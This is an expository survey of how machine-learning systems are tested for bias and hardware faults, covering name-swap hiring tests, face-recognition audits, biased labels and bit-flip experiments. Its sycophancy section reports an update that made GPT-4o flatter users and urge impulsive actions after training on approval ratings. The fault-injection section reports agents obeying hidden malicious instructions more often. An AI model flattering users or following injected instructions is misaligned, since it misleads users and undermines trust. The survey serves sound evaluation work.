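Suppose the company eliminates every source of variation from its pedestrian detector. It fixes the training seed, uses one type of processor, and makes the verifier follow the exact order and precision of the deployed arithmetic. The verifier's proofs now apply to the device in the car, and engineers can reproduce any failure from a stored image. Both results help, especially in finding faults in the surrounding software.

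Even with repeatable computation, the detector misses the same 60 wheelchair users on every run, and the company still has no formula for "pedestrian" to verify it against. Randomness mostly adds work that engineers can estimate, such as a third more computing time or a few hundred extra answers per comparison. For learned bias, the missing specification is the larger difficulty.

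## Can tests find bias when no correct answer is specified?

For many tasks, testers have no test oracle, which is a way to determine whether an output is correct. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) explains that this test-oracle problem also covers cases where an oracle would require too many resources to obtain and apply. An employer that screens job applications with a language model has this problem, because nobody knows for certain which of 10,000 applicants deserved an interview.

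Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing outputs with each other. A tester who doesn't know the square of 173.2 can still check that a program gives the same result for −173.2. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form of a metamorphic relation as

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;R_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

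*Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a republished report from 1998, introduced a method for testing ordinary programs using two relations. R_i is a relation between inputs, such as "one is the negative of the other", and R_o is the relation their outputs should then have, such as "they are equal". If the inputs satisfy R_i but the outputs violate R_o, at least one output is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

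Individual fairness is also a metamorphic relation. A test checks only the pairs of inputs it runs, so it can be used on a model of any size, including a commercial model whose weights are secret.

### Changing only the name

Gao, Jiang and Yan used this approach in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) to test 14 language models for racial bias. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

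GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. The applicant with the White-associated name got the only "yes" in 953 of these pairs, and the other applicant got it in 443.

Under the strictest rule, all 1,396 pairs are violations. But language models can vary even at temperature zero, the setting Gao and colleagues used, so some pairs might have differed even if both applicants had had the same name. Such noise should favour each name equally often. McNemar's test therefore asks whether the two counts, b and c, differ by more than chance would explain:

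$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{1396}\approx 186$$

If the model had no preference, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The gap in interview rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Because the four pairs from each advertisement are not fully independent, Gao and colleagues resampled whole advertisements and got a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

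Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black-associated names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured White-associated names. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. A tester who looked only for discrimination against Black applicants would have missed this reversal.

With enough pairs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so testers also need a limit on its size. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, proposes such limits for software that ranks applicants. The software passes a test if changing a protected characteristic shifts the average score by at most 0.02 and moves at most 5% of applicants into or out of the shortlist.

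In Yashwant and colleagues' illustrative data, with 500 pairs per change, one change raised the average score by 0.0074, which was statistically significant but well within the limit. The same change moved applicants by an average of 5.3 places in a ranking of 100, just over the limit of five, so scores and rankings gave different verdicts. The researchers recommend setting limits before seeing any results, since testers could otherwise pick limits that give the verdict they want.

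A test that only limits the share of changed decisions can also miss a consistent preference. Gemma 4 31B, one of the models Gao and colleagues tested, gave different answers in only 2.3% of pairs, which would be within a 5% limit, yet it significantly favoured Black-associated names.

### Automated searches

Gao and colleagues chose their own test cases, but software can also search for applicants whose decision depends on a protected attribute. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of

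$$f(x,g)=x-30-2g$$

and approves anyone who scores above zero. Income x is a whole number of thousands from 1 to 100, and g is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Group A applicants then need an income of 31, and group B applicants need 33. Changing the group alters the decision only at incomes of 31 and 32, or 2% of the possible values.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes Themis, a tool that finds such cases by random sampling. The user lists the input columns and their permitted values. Themis fills in rows at random, varies the protected attribute and records how often the decision changes. It stops when its estimate of that rate, which would be around 2% in the lending example, is precise enough.

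Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 systems for predicting income or credit risk, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. The systems used older kinds of model, such as decision trees and logistic regression. One decision tree, trained not to discriminate by gender, approved men and women at rates that differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender altered its decision for 11.27% of inputs. The rates can be close even when gender affects many decisions, because those that favour men for some inputs and women for others cancel out. In another system, changing country and race together could alter the decision for 98.1% of inputs.

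The number of tests depends on how many combinations of columns the user wants to check. If a system discriminates on race by more than a chosen threshold, it also does so on race and age together, so Themis can skip the larger combination. Skipping such combinations reduced the number of tests from 205,000 to 279 for the system with the 98.1% result, but only from 235,625 to 200,528 for another.

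Galhotra and colleagues also prove that, over the full input space, the gap between group rates cannot exceed the share of inputs whose decision changes. This guarantee does not extend to real applicants, as the earlier lending model with the postcode rule shows. Galhotra and colleagues call a gap within a particular set of applicants "apparent discrimination" and note that it depends on the operational profile.

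Random sampling is inefficient when discriminatory inputs are rare. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) explains that Aequitas adds a second phase. After finding a discriminatory row at random, it makes small changes to the unprotected columns, assuming that similar rows are likely to be discriminatory too. In the lending example, finding a discriminatory row at 31 would soon lead it to 32.

Gradient-guided tools rely less on chance because they use the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each column would raise or lower the network's score. For example, an applicant who earns 50 scores 20 in group A and 18 in group B, so the loan is approved either way. The gradient shows that a lower income reduces the score, so the search lowers the income to bring the score closer to the approval limit, where changing the group is more likely to change the decision. *Automatic Fairness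 Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of search from tables to text. Retraining on the cases the search found reduced discrimination by an average of 57% to 60%.

Computing the gradient directly requires access to the network's weights. *MAFT* (2024) estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It starts from 1,000 rows and tries 1,000 variations around each discriminatory one, up to a million in total. It performed as well as EIDIG, a leading tool that uses the weights, and found far more discriminatory cases than Aequitas or the earlier gradient-guided tool ADF.

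These totals are a poor guide to how many people a model affects, because a search that targets cases near the approval threshold will find more discriminatory cases than an ordinary sample would.

### How often people confirm the alarms

Cho and colleagues tested metamorphic relations on language models at a much larger scale. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer" and "adding an irrelevant sentence should change nothing". They used these to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old, on four language tasks. They excluded papers that dealt only with fairness, so their results concern the reliability of the method more than the extent of bias.

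The models violated the expected relation in 18% of 561,267 tests. GPT-4 did so in 14% of its tests, Llama in 18% and Hermes in 21%. Violation rates for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%.

The researchers then examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real faults among all violations could differ. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the testing tool, reports that the false-alarm rate varied from 0% to 70% across relations and tasks.

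Many false alarms arose because the software changed the input too much. For example, a relation that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question hard to understand. Other false alarms arose when answers were compared. A model might describe Charles II as Charles I's "son" in one answer and his "successor" in another, and both are correct.

Randomness was a smaller problem. Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 violating tests until each had run ten times. The model violated the relation in at least six runs for 62% of these tests, but in five or fewer for the rest, so a single violation is still fairly weak evidence.

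### Consistent but wrong

As with proofs of individual fairness, a model passes most of these tests if it makes the same mistake on both inputs.

Cho and colleagues could measure this problem because their datasets had correct answers. In about 27% of tests the original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% it was wrong and the relation failed. Metamorphic testing therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers, and about seven in eight in question answering. In about 11% of all tests the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model got the altered version wrong, an error that testing only the original answers would have missed.

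In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) found similar behaviour in hiring. Of the eight AI platforms he audited, several that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant work experience. He calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality".

One remedy is to add a relation for which the model has to change its answer in a known direction. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had language models write a résumé for a real job advertisement and then add or remove one to three relevant qualifications. The screening model should always choose the better-qualified candidate. In other pairs, the qualifications were the same but the résumés suggested a different race or gender, and the model should decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, four of the nine models scored as follows:

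| Model | Chose the better-qualified candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |

On equal pairs alone, Llama 3.3 looks as fair as Claude Sonnet 4. But on unequal pairs, Llama often declines to choose even when one candidate is clearly better. Gemma picks the better candidate in unequal pairs, but it also usually picks one in equal pairs, where there is no reason to.

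### What else changes with the name

Changing a candidate's name may also change information that an employer could legitimately use. When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified candidates, many chose White men least often. For a job that required German, the gaps were smaller or reversed. The researchers suggest that the language requirement had some effect, perhaps because the models treated names as clues to who spoke German. A tester can reduce this problem by stating on both résumés how well the candidate speaks German. If the name still affects the choice, language ability is a much less convincing explanation.

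Tabular data can have the same problem. The credit data that Galhotra and colleagues used combine gender and marital status in one column, so a decision that changes with that column may depend on marital status rather than gender.

Language models that write test cases can accidentally introduce unintended differences between them. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model might change how qualified a candidate seems while adding a demographic detail, and they separate the two steps to reduce this risk. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 of their generated pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. Such checks take little work compared with labelling thousands of real applications, but they cover only a sample.

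### Inputs that nobody would submit

An automated search for bias may report discrimination against a person who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which reviews such search tools, notes that the ones with full access to the model often fail to produce realistic examples.

*Latent Imitator* (2023) addresses this by searching the inputs of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic records. It approximates the tested model's decision boundary in that input space and looks for discriminatory cases near the boundary. These cases should look more like real people, but the search, like the proofs over generated pictures, covers only what the generator can produce.

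Galhotra and colleagues argue the opposite, that restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. Even an unrealistic pair of inputs can prove that the model uses the protected attribute, which may be enough to justify an investigation. But to estimate how many people are affected, a tester needs inputs like those the system will receive. Castleman and colleagues therefore repeated their test with anonymised résumés from Reddit. The models chose the better-qualified candidate less often, by nine percentage points on average, so the artificial résumés had made the task look somewhat easier than it was. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

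### Who thinks of the relation

A metamorphic relation is a partial specification that somebody has to write. According to *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), people usually identify these relations by hand, which requires a deep understanding of the system and its purpose.

For the invented pedestrian detector, a suitable relation would be that swapping a person on foot for a wheelchair user in the same scene should not change whether the detector reports a pedestrian. Suppose the company makes 200 such pairs, and the detector finds 198 of the people on foot but only 140 of the wheelchair users. At least 58 pairs must violate the relation, so the company has found the bias without defining "pedestrian" in pixels. But if its testers think only of rain, darkness and dirty lenses, even a million tests may not include a wheelchair user.

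Language models can help extend the list. Cho and colleagues cite several projects that use them to propose relations, although for conventional software. *GenFair* (2025) generates varied prompts, including ones that combine several protected attributes, and compares the tone of a model's replies. A language model could probably suggest wheelchairs, crutches and pushchairs within seconds. But it might also wrongly suggest that replacing a pedestrian with a shop mannequin should leave the output unchanged, so someone who understands the task still has to decide which relations should hold.

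## What does testing on labelled data reveal, and what does it miss?

A labelled test compares each output with a supplied answer, so it can catch an error that a metamorphic test misses because the model makes the same mistake on both inputs. It can also measure how often the system fails. It will still miss a systematic error if it includes too few of the affected cases, if the labels are wrong, or if nobody measures the quality that the error affects.

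### Testing on an operational profile

If the company wants to know how often its pedestrian detector will miss people on real streets, it needs test images that resemble what the car will meet, in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that test results can support predictions only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. They add that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

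The detector's overall miss rate of 1.58% assumed that 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs. Near a hospital, where 10% might, its miss rates of 1% and 30% for the two groups would give

$$0.9\times 1\% + 0.1\times 30\% = 3.9\%$$

which is almost twice the acceptance limit of 2%, although the detector itself has not changed. An engineer who knows the miss rate for each group can do this calculation for any street. An engineer who knows only the overall rate cannot. Even the first engineer has to assume that each group's miss rate stays the same from place to place, which might fail if the hospital's wheelchairs look different from those in the test.

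### The rule of three

Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. This does not prove that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the case in which every input has the same probability p of causing a failure. The probability that n independent inputs cause none is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, a tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

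$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, the company must therefore test it on about 300 of them without a miss. If it draws pedestrians at random and 2% use wheelchairs, it has to collect and label data on about 15,000 pedestrians to get those 300. Its existing test includes only 200 wheelchair users, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the miss rate was probably below 1.5%. If the test plan allows one miss, the company needs about 475 wheelchair users.

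The company can avoid most of this work by searching specifically for wheelchair users, provided it finds a representative range of them. The 300 cases also have to be independent, so 300 frames from a video of one woman crossing a road would be much closer to one case than to 300.

Finding a large error takes far less data than ruling out a small one. If a detector misses 30% of wheelchair users, testing it on nine of them gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss. A few dozen people in each group would be enough to show that it does worse on wheelchair users than on people on foot. The 15,000 pedestrians are needed to rule out a small error, but a company that only wants to know whether it has a serious problem can start with photographs taken in an afternoon.

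### Failure rates too low to test

For the most critical systems, testing would take impossibly long to show that the required reliability has been met. Butler and Finelli consider a requirement that a system fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even if 10,000 copies were tested side by side, the first failure would take about 114 years on average. Requirements this strict can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one failure per billion hours gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

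Butler and Finelli also consider fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement. They use data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the system handles ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion requirement allows a failure rate of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the observed trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

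Further testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analyse the debugging records of a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

They also approach the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates what an observer already believed. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

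$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. An observer who wants to claim a million failure-free hours from a test of 1,000 must already believe most of the claim before testing starts. A good record in earlier projects helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten attempts, similar reasoning gives the next attempt a 92% chance of success, far below the confidence required.

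These arguments limit what a company can claim about the safety of its car, and they apply to conventional software as much as to networks. They matter less for finding bias, because ordinary tests can easily measure miss rates of 1% and 30%. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards. This warning matters more for networks, because retraining can alter every weight, whereas a programmer's fix may alter one line. A clean record with the old weights is therefore weak evidence about the new ones.

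### Splitting the results by group

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring performance separately for each group or kind of input. Its best-known use in machine learning is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Because they had labelled each face by skin type as well as sex, they could calculate an error rate for every combination:

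| System | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall figures, between 88% and 94% correct, don't show that two of the systems were wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have revealed only part of the problem, because Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men.

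When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had rates of 31% and 22.5%. The comparison suggests that publishing a group's error rate can push a company to reduce it, though the first three companies might have improved anyway.

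In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), a later and much larger study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They used 18 million images of 8 million people. The rate of false matches, in which an algorithm mistakes two people for one, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of missed matches usually varied by a factor of less than three. False matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. This exception suggests that training data is a cause, although NIST did not test this directly.

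A British case shows how long such an error can go unmeasured. UK police forces search about 19 million custody photographs with a face recognition system that was added to the Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded in 2021. In late 2023 the government commissioned an independent test of the system's accuracy for different groups, according to the official *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images.

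When the person being searched for was in the database and the system returned its best match, that match was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so any group's results would look almost perfect. The disparities appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, with the system set to report only matches above a similarity score of 0.8. The system wrongly reported a match in 2.7% of these searches. The rate was 3.8% for women, 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

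Raising the score to 0.9 removed every false match but produced a different disparity. The system now found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Testers therefore have to choose which groups to compare, which kind of error to count and at which setting. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that, according to the *Summary*, can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

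### When a group is too small

The laboratory's test included 60 Black women. Its estimate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between about 5% and 15%. Even with this imprecision, the estimate is far above the rate for Black men.

None of the 86 white men had a false match at a score of 0.8, and the laboratory gives a standard error of 0.0%. The usual formula always gives zero when there are no errors, so this figure doesn't show that the true error rate is zero. By the rule of three, up to about 3.5% of white men might trigger at least one false match in a test like this. This estimate uses the number of volunteers rather than photographs because several photographs of one man are not independent.

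The same laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This criterion is easier to meet in a small test, and with five people in each group, almost any system would pass. The laboratory acknowledges that a smaller set of volunteers would have made differences harder to detect, but setting a maximum acceptable difference, as in the hiring tests described earlier, would avoid the problem.

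Essex Police commissioned two studies of the algorithm in its live facial recognition system, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. In the first, by University of Cambridge researchers, 188 actors walked past working police cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, and that it identified Black participants more often than others, a statistically significant difference. The second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, used footage from earlier trials. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that in this study, too, the system matched Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

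Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge results and resumed them after receiving both studies. Its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) concludes that the system is equitable at the chosen setting. The two studies do not really contradict each other about who gets identified, since both found differences in the same direction, but their overall identification rates differ. The laboratory measured a rate of 89% with a watchlist of 18,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*, while the Cambridge street test measured roughly 50%. The studies differed in several ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one cause, but the Cambridge set-up was closer to the operational profile.

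Essex Police also writes that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. But Wilding and Booth quote the Cambridge report as saying that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black 3.8% of the time, and three or more would be Black 17% of the time. Since one fewer Black person among the six would make the result no longer significant, six cases are too few to settle whether false identifications were disproportionate.

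Results from street deployments alone won't fill this gap. Officers can check whether an alert is correct, but there is no record of the wanted people who walk past unrecognised. Essex Police also does not routinely collect demographic data about its watchlists.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

All these tests started with a list of groups. If nobody at the pedestrian-detection company thinks to list wheelchair users, the company won't calculate the miss rate for them. Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, instead searches the model's errors for groups with high error rates.

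For tables, a program can simply try combinations of columns, such as "over 60 and self-employed", and report those with unusually many errors. Images have no such columns. *Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), gets around this in three steps:

1. A second network, trained on pictures and their captions, turns each test image into a vector, so that images with similar content lie close together.
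2. A clustering algorithm groups the images using these vectors together with the correct labels and the tested model's outputs. Images in one cluster thus look alike and tend to produce the same kind of error.
3. The method compares each cluster with a large set of phrases and reports the phrase that fits best.

In the invented test, the first step would probably place the 60 missed wheelchair users near each other, because captions often mention wheelchairs. The third step might then produce "a person in a wheelchair". If it did, the company would learn of a group it had never listed.

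Researchers test how often this works by planting weaknesses on purpose, for example by making one kind of image rare in the training data or tying a class to a misleading cue, and then checking whether the method recovers the affected images. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this in 1,235 settings. Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the group's exact name in 35% of settings. A reported cluster is a useful lead, but because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the planted weaknesses, a report with no clusters is little evidence that a model has none.

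The more groups a program checks, the more will show poor performance by chance. Suppose a test set records 20 yes-or-no attributes. That gives 40 groups defined by one attribute and 760 defined by two, 800 in all. If the system performed equally well on every group and the program tested each at the 5% level, the system would still appear to perform poorly on about 40 of them.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Correcting for 800 comparisons raises the number of cases needed to detect a difference between failure rates of 30% and 20% from about 290 per group to about 870. Another approach is to split the data, search one half freely, and test only the best few candidates on the other half. With five candidates, the second half needs only about 430 cases per group.

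Comparing even a few groups can produce false alarms. The National Physical Laboratory made 12 main comparisons in its 2025 test, six for each kind of error. If there had been no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 46%. The laboratory mentions corrections for multiple comparisons but states that it did not need them. With a correction, its largest findings, including the gap between Black women and Black men, would still be statistically significant, but the overall gap between women and men (p = 0.025) would not.

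### When the label is wrong

Domino and the other methods in this section count errors by comparing outputs with labels, so they miss errors caused by a bias that the labels share with the model.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). A large American hospital used commercial software to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and its developers had trained it to predict how much the patient's care would cost in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, and race was not an input.

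The researchers also compared the scores with the patients' actual health. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same illnesses, because they received less care. Software that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. If the hospital had enrolled equally ill patients at equal rates, Black patients' share of automatic enrolments would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

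Testing on ten million more patients would only have confirmed that the cost predictions were accurate. Splitting the results by race would not have revealed the bias either, since the predictions were accurate for both races. The researchers found the bias because the hospital's records included diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could check the predictions against something other than cost. When they worked with the manufacturer to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess of illness among Black patients fell by 84%.

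The detector whose annotators marked only people "walking or standing" also needs to be tested on images labelled by different people with different instructions. A few hundred such images could expose the mistake.

### When nobody measures the quality

A release test can also measure the wrong things, even with correct labels and plenty of cases. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI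 gave more weight to the other test results and released the update. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began to restore the old version.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour, a kind of specification, already discouraged it. The company had discussed the risk internally, and some of its researchers were working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

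Another weakness of the A/B tests was that one of their measures was the same kind of user rating used to train the update. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes may have favoured agreeable answers. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval will increase flattery, and the increase will count as an improvement in a test that measures approval. User approval was a proxy for helpfulness, much as cost was a proxy for health at the hospital, so a larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

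A less harmful error took longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No drop in test scores drew attention to the habit. After users complained about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone in November 2025, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal tics. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's release.

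The increase in goblin mentions did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced many more. OpenAI then split the answers by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. This led the investigators to the training signal for that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The mentions had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because developers reused the model's outputs as training data.

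Once someone suspected that ChatGPT was overusing the word "goblin", the habit could be measured by counting the word, and splitting the counts by personality showed where to look for the cause. Until then, nobody had found an explanation, despite the enormous volume of everyday use. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested that model noticed the goblins immediately.

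## What does fault injection measure in a neural network?

In fault injection, an engineer deliberately introduces a fault and measures its effect on the system. Most fault injection experiments on neural networks imitate hardware faults, such as a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1. Injected faults are more like learned errors when engineers corrupt the training data, or plant a flaw to see if a test finds it.

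### One bit in one weight

Many networks store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. In the float16 format, one bit holds the sign s, five bits hold the exponent e and ten bits hold the mantissa m, which supplies the digits:

$$w=(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-15}\times\Big(1+\frac{m}{1024}\Big)$$

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and m = 0. Radiation or a worn circuit could flip any of its 16 bits:

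| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The damaged weight then dominates its neuron's sum. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by only 0.1 per cent.

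Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how the position of a flipped bit affects a model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions. Microsoft's Phi model answered 84% of them correctly without faults. When a flip hit the highest exponent bit of an intermediate result, accuracy fell to 63%, while flips in other positions left it above 80%. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the highest one can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸. Of the formats compared, bfloat16 recovered worst from faults and integer formats recovered best.

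### How a campaign works

A fault injection campaign has four steps:

1. Engineers choose a fault model, which describes what can go wrong, for example "one random bit flips in one random weight".
2. They run the network on a set of test inputs without faults. This is the reference run, or "golden run".
3. They inject a fault and run the same inputs again.
4. They compare the two runs, then repeat the process with many other faults.

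The choice of fault model depends on which faults the hardware can correct. Much computer memory has error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit. *ReaLM* (2025) therefore assumes that memory is reliable and injects faults only into calculations. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flip two bits in the same weight, which the usual codes cannot repair. Huang and colleagues flip single bits in both weights and calculations, partly because some processors lack full ECC protection.

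The campaign covered three language models with up to 8.5 billion parameters and 13 tasks, with ten injections for each test question. The models always output the highest-scoring token so that runs were repeatable. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to about four percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and five on tasks such as writing code. Faults in the last three or four blocks of layers did the most harm, because few later calculations could dampen them.

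Such averages can hide a rare but dangerous fault. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) cites earlier work in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. It then shows that an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do much more damage.

Rubey and colleagues found a similar contrast in AI agents, which are language models that use software tools over several steps. They compared more than 2,400 clean runs with more than 4,300 runs that each contained a random fault. On average, faults hardly changed how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. But when the researchers took one fault that had led an agent to obey such instructions and repeated it across all the tasks, the attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43%. The agent still completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before,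 so a test of normal performance would not have exposed the fault.

Agents sometimes recovered from faults. With one model, they still completed the task after about a quarter of malformed tool calls, for example by noticing that a change had not taken effect and trying again. They never recovered when a fault made the model repeat a single token until it reached its length limit. Faults made the main model produce 38% more text, and these repetitions accounted for nearly all of the increase.

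### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), it caused 1.4% of the unexpected processor interruptions while Meta was training Llama 3, and Google observed it every week or two while training Gemini.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects calculation errors during training at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The system looks for suspicious calculations, then checks them by repeating them or comparing them with a second calculation that should give an identical result. In 35 million processor-hours, it identified 18 incidents and 13 faulty graphics processors. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 processors would have an incident about every eight days. The system slowed training by 0.86%.

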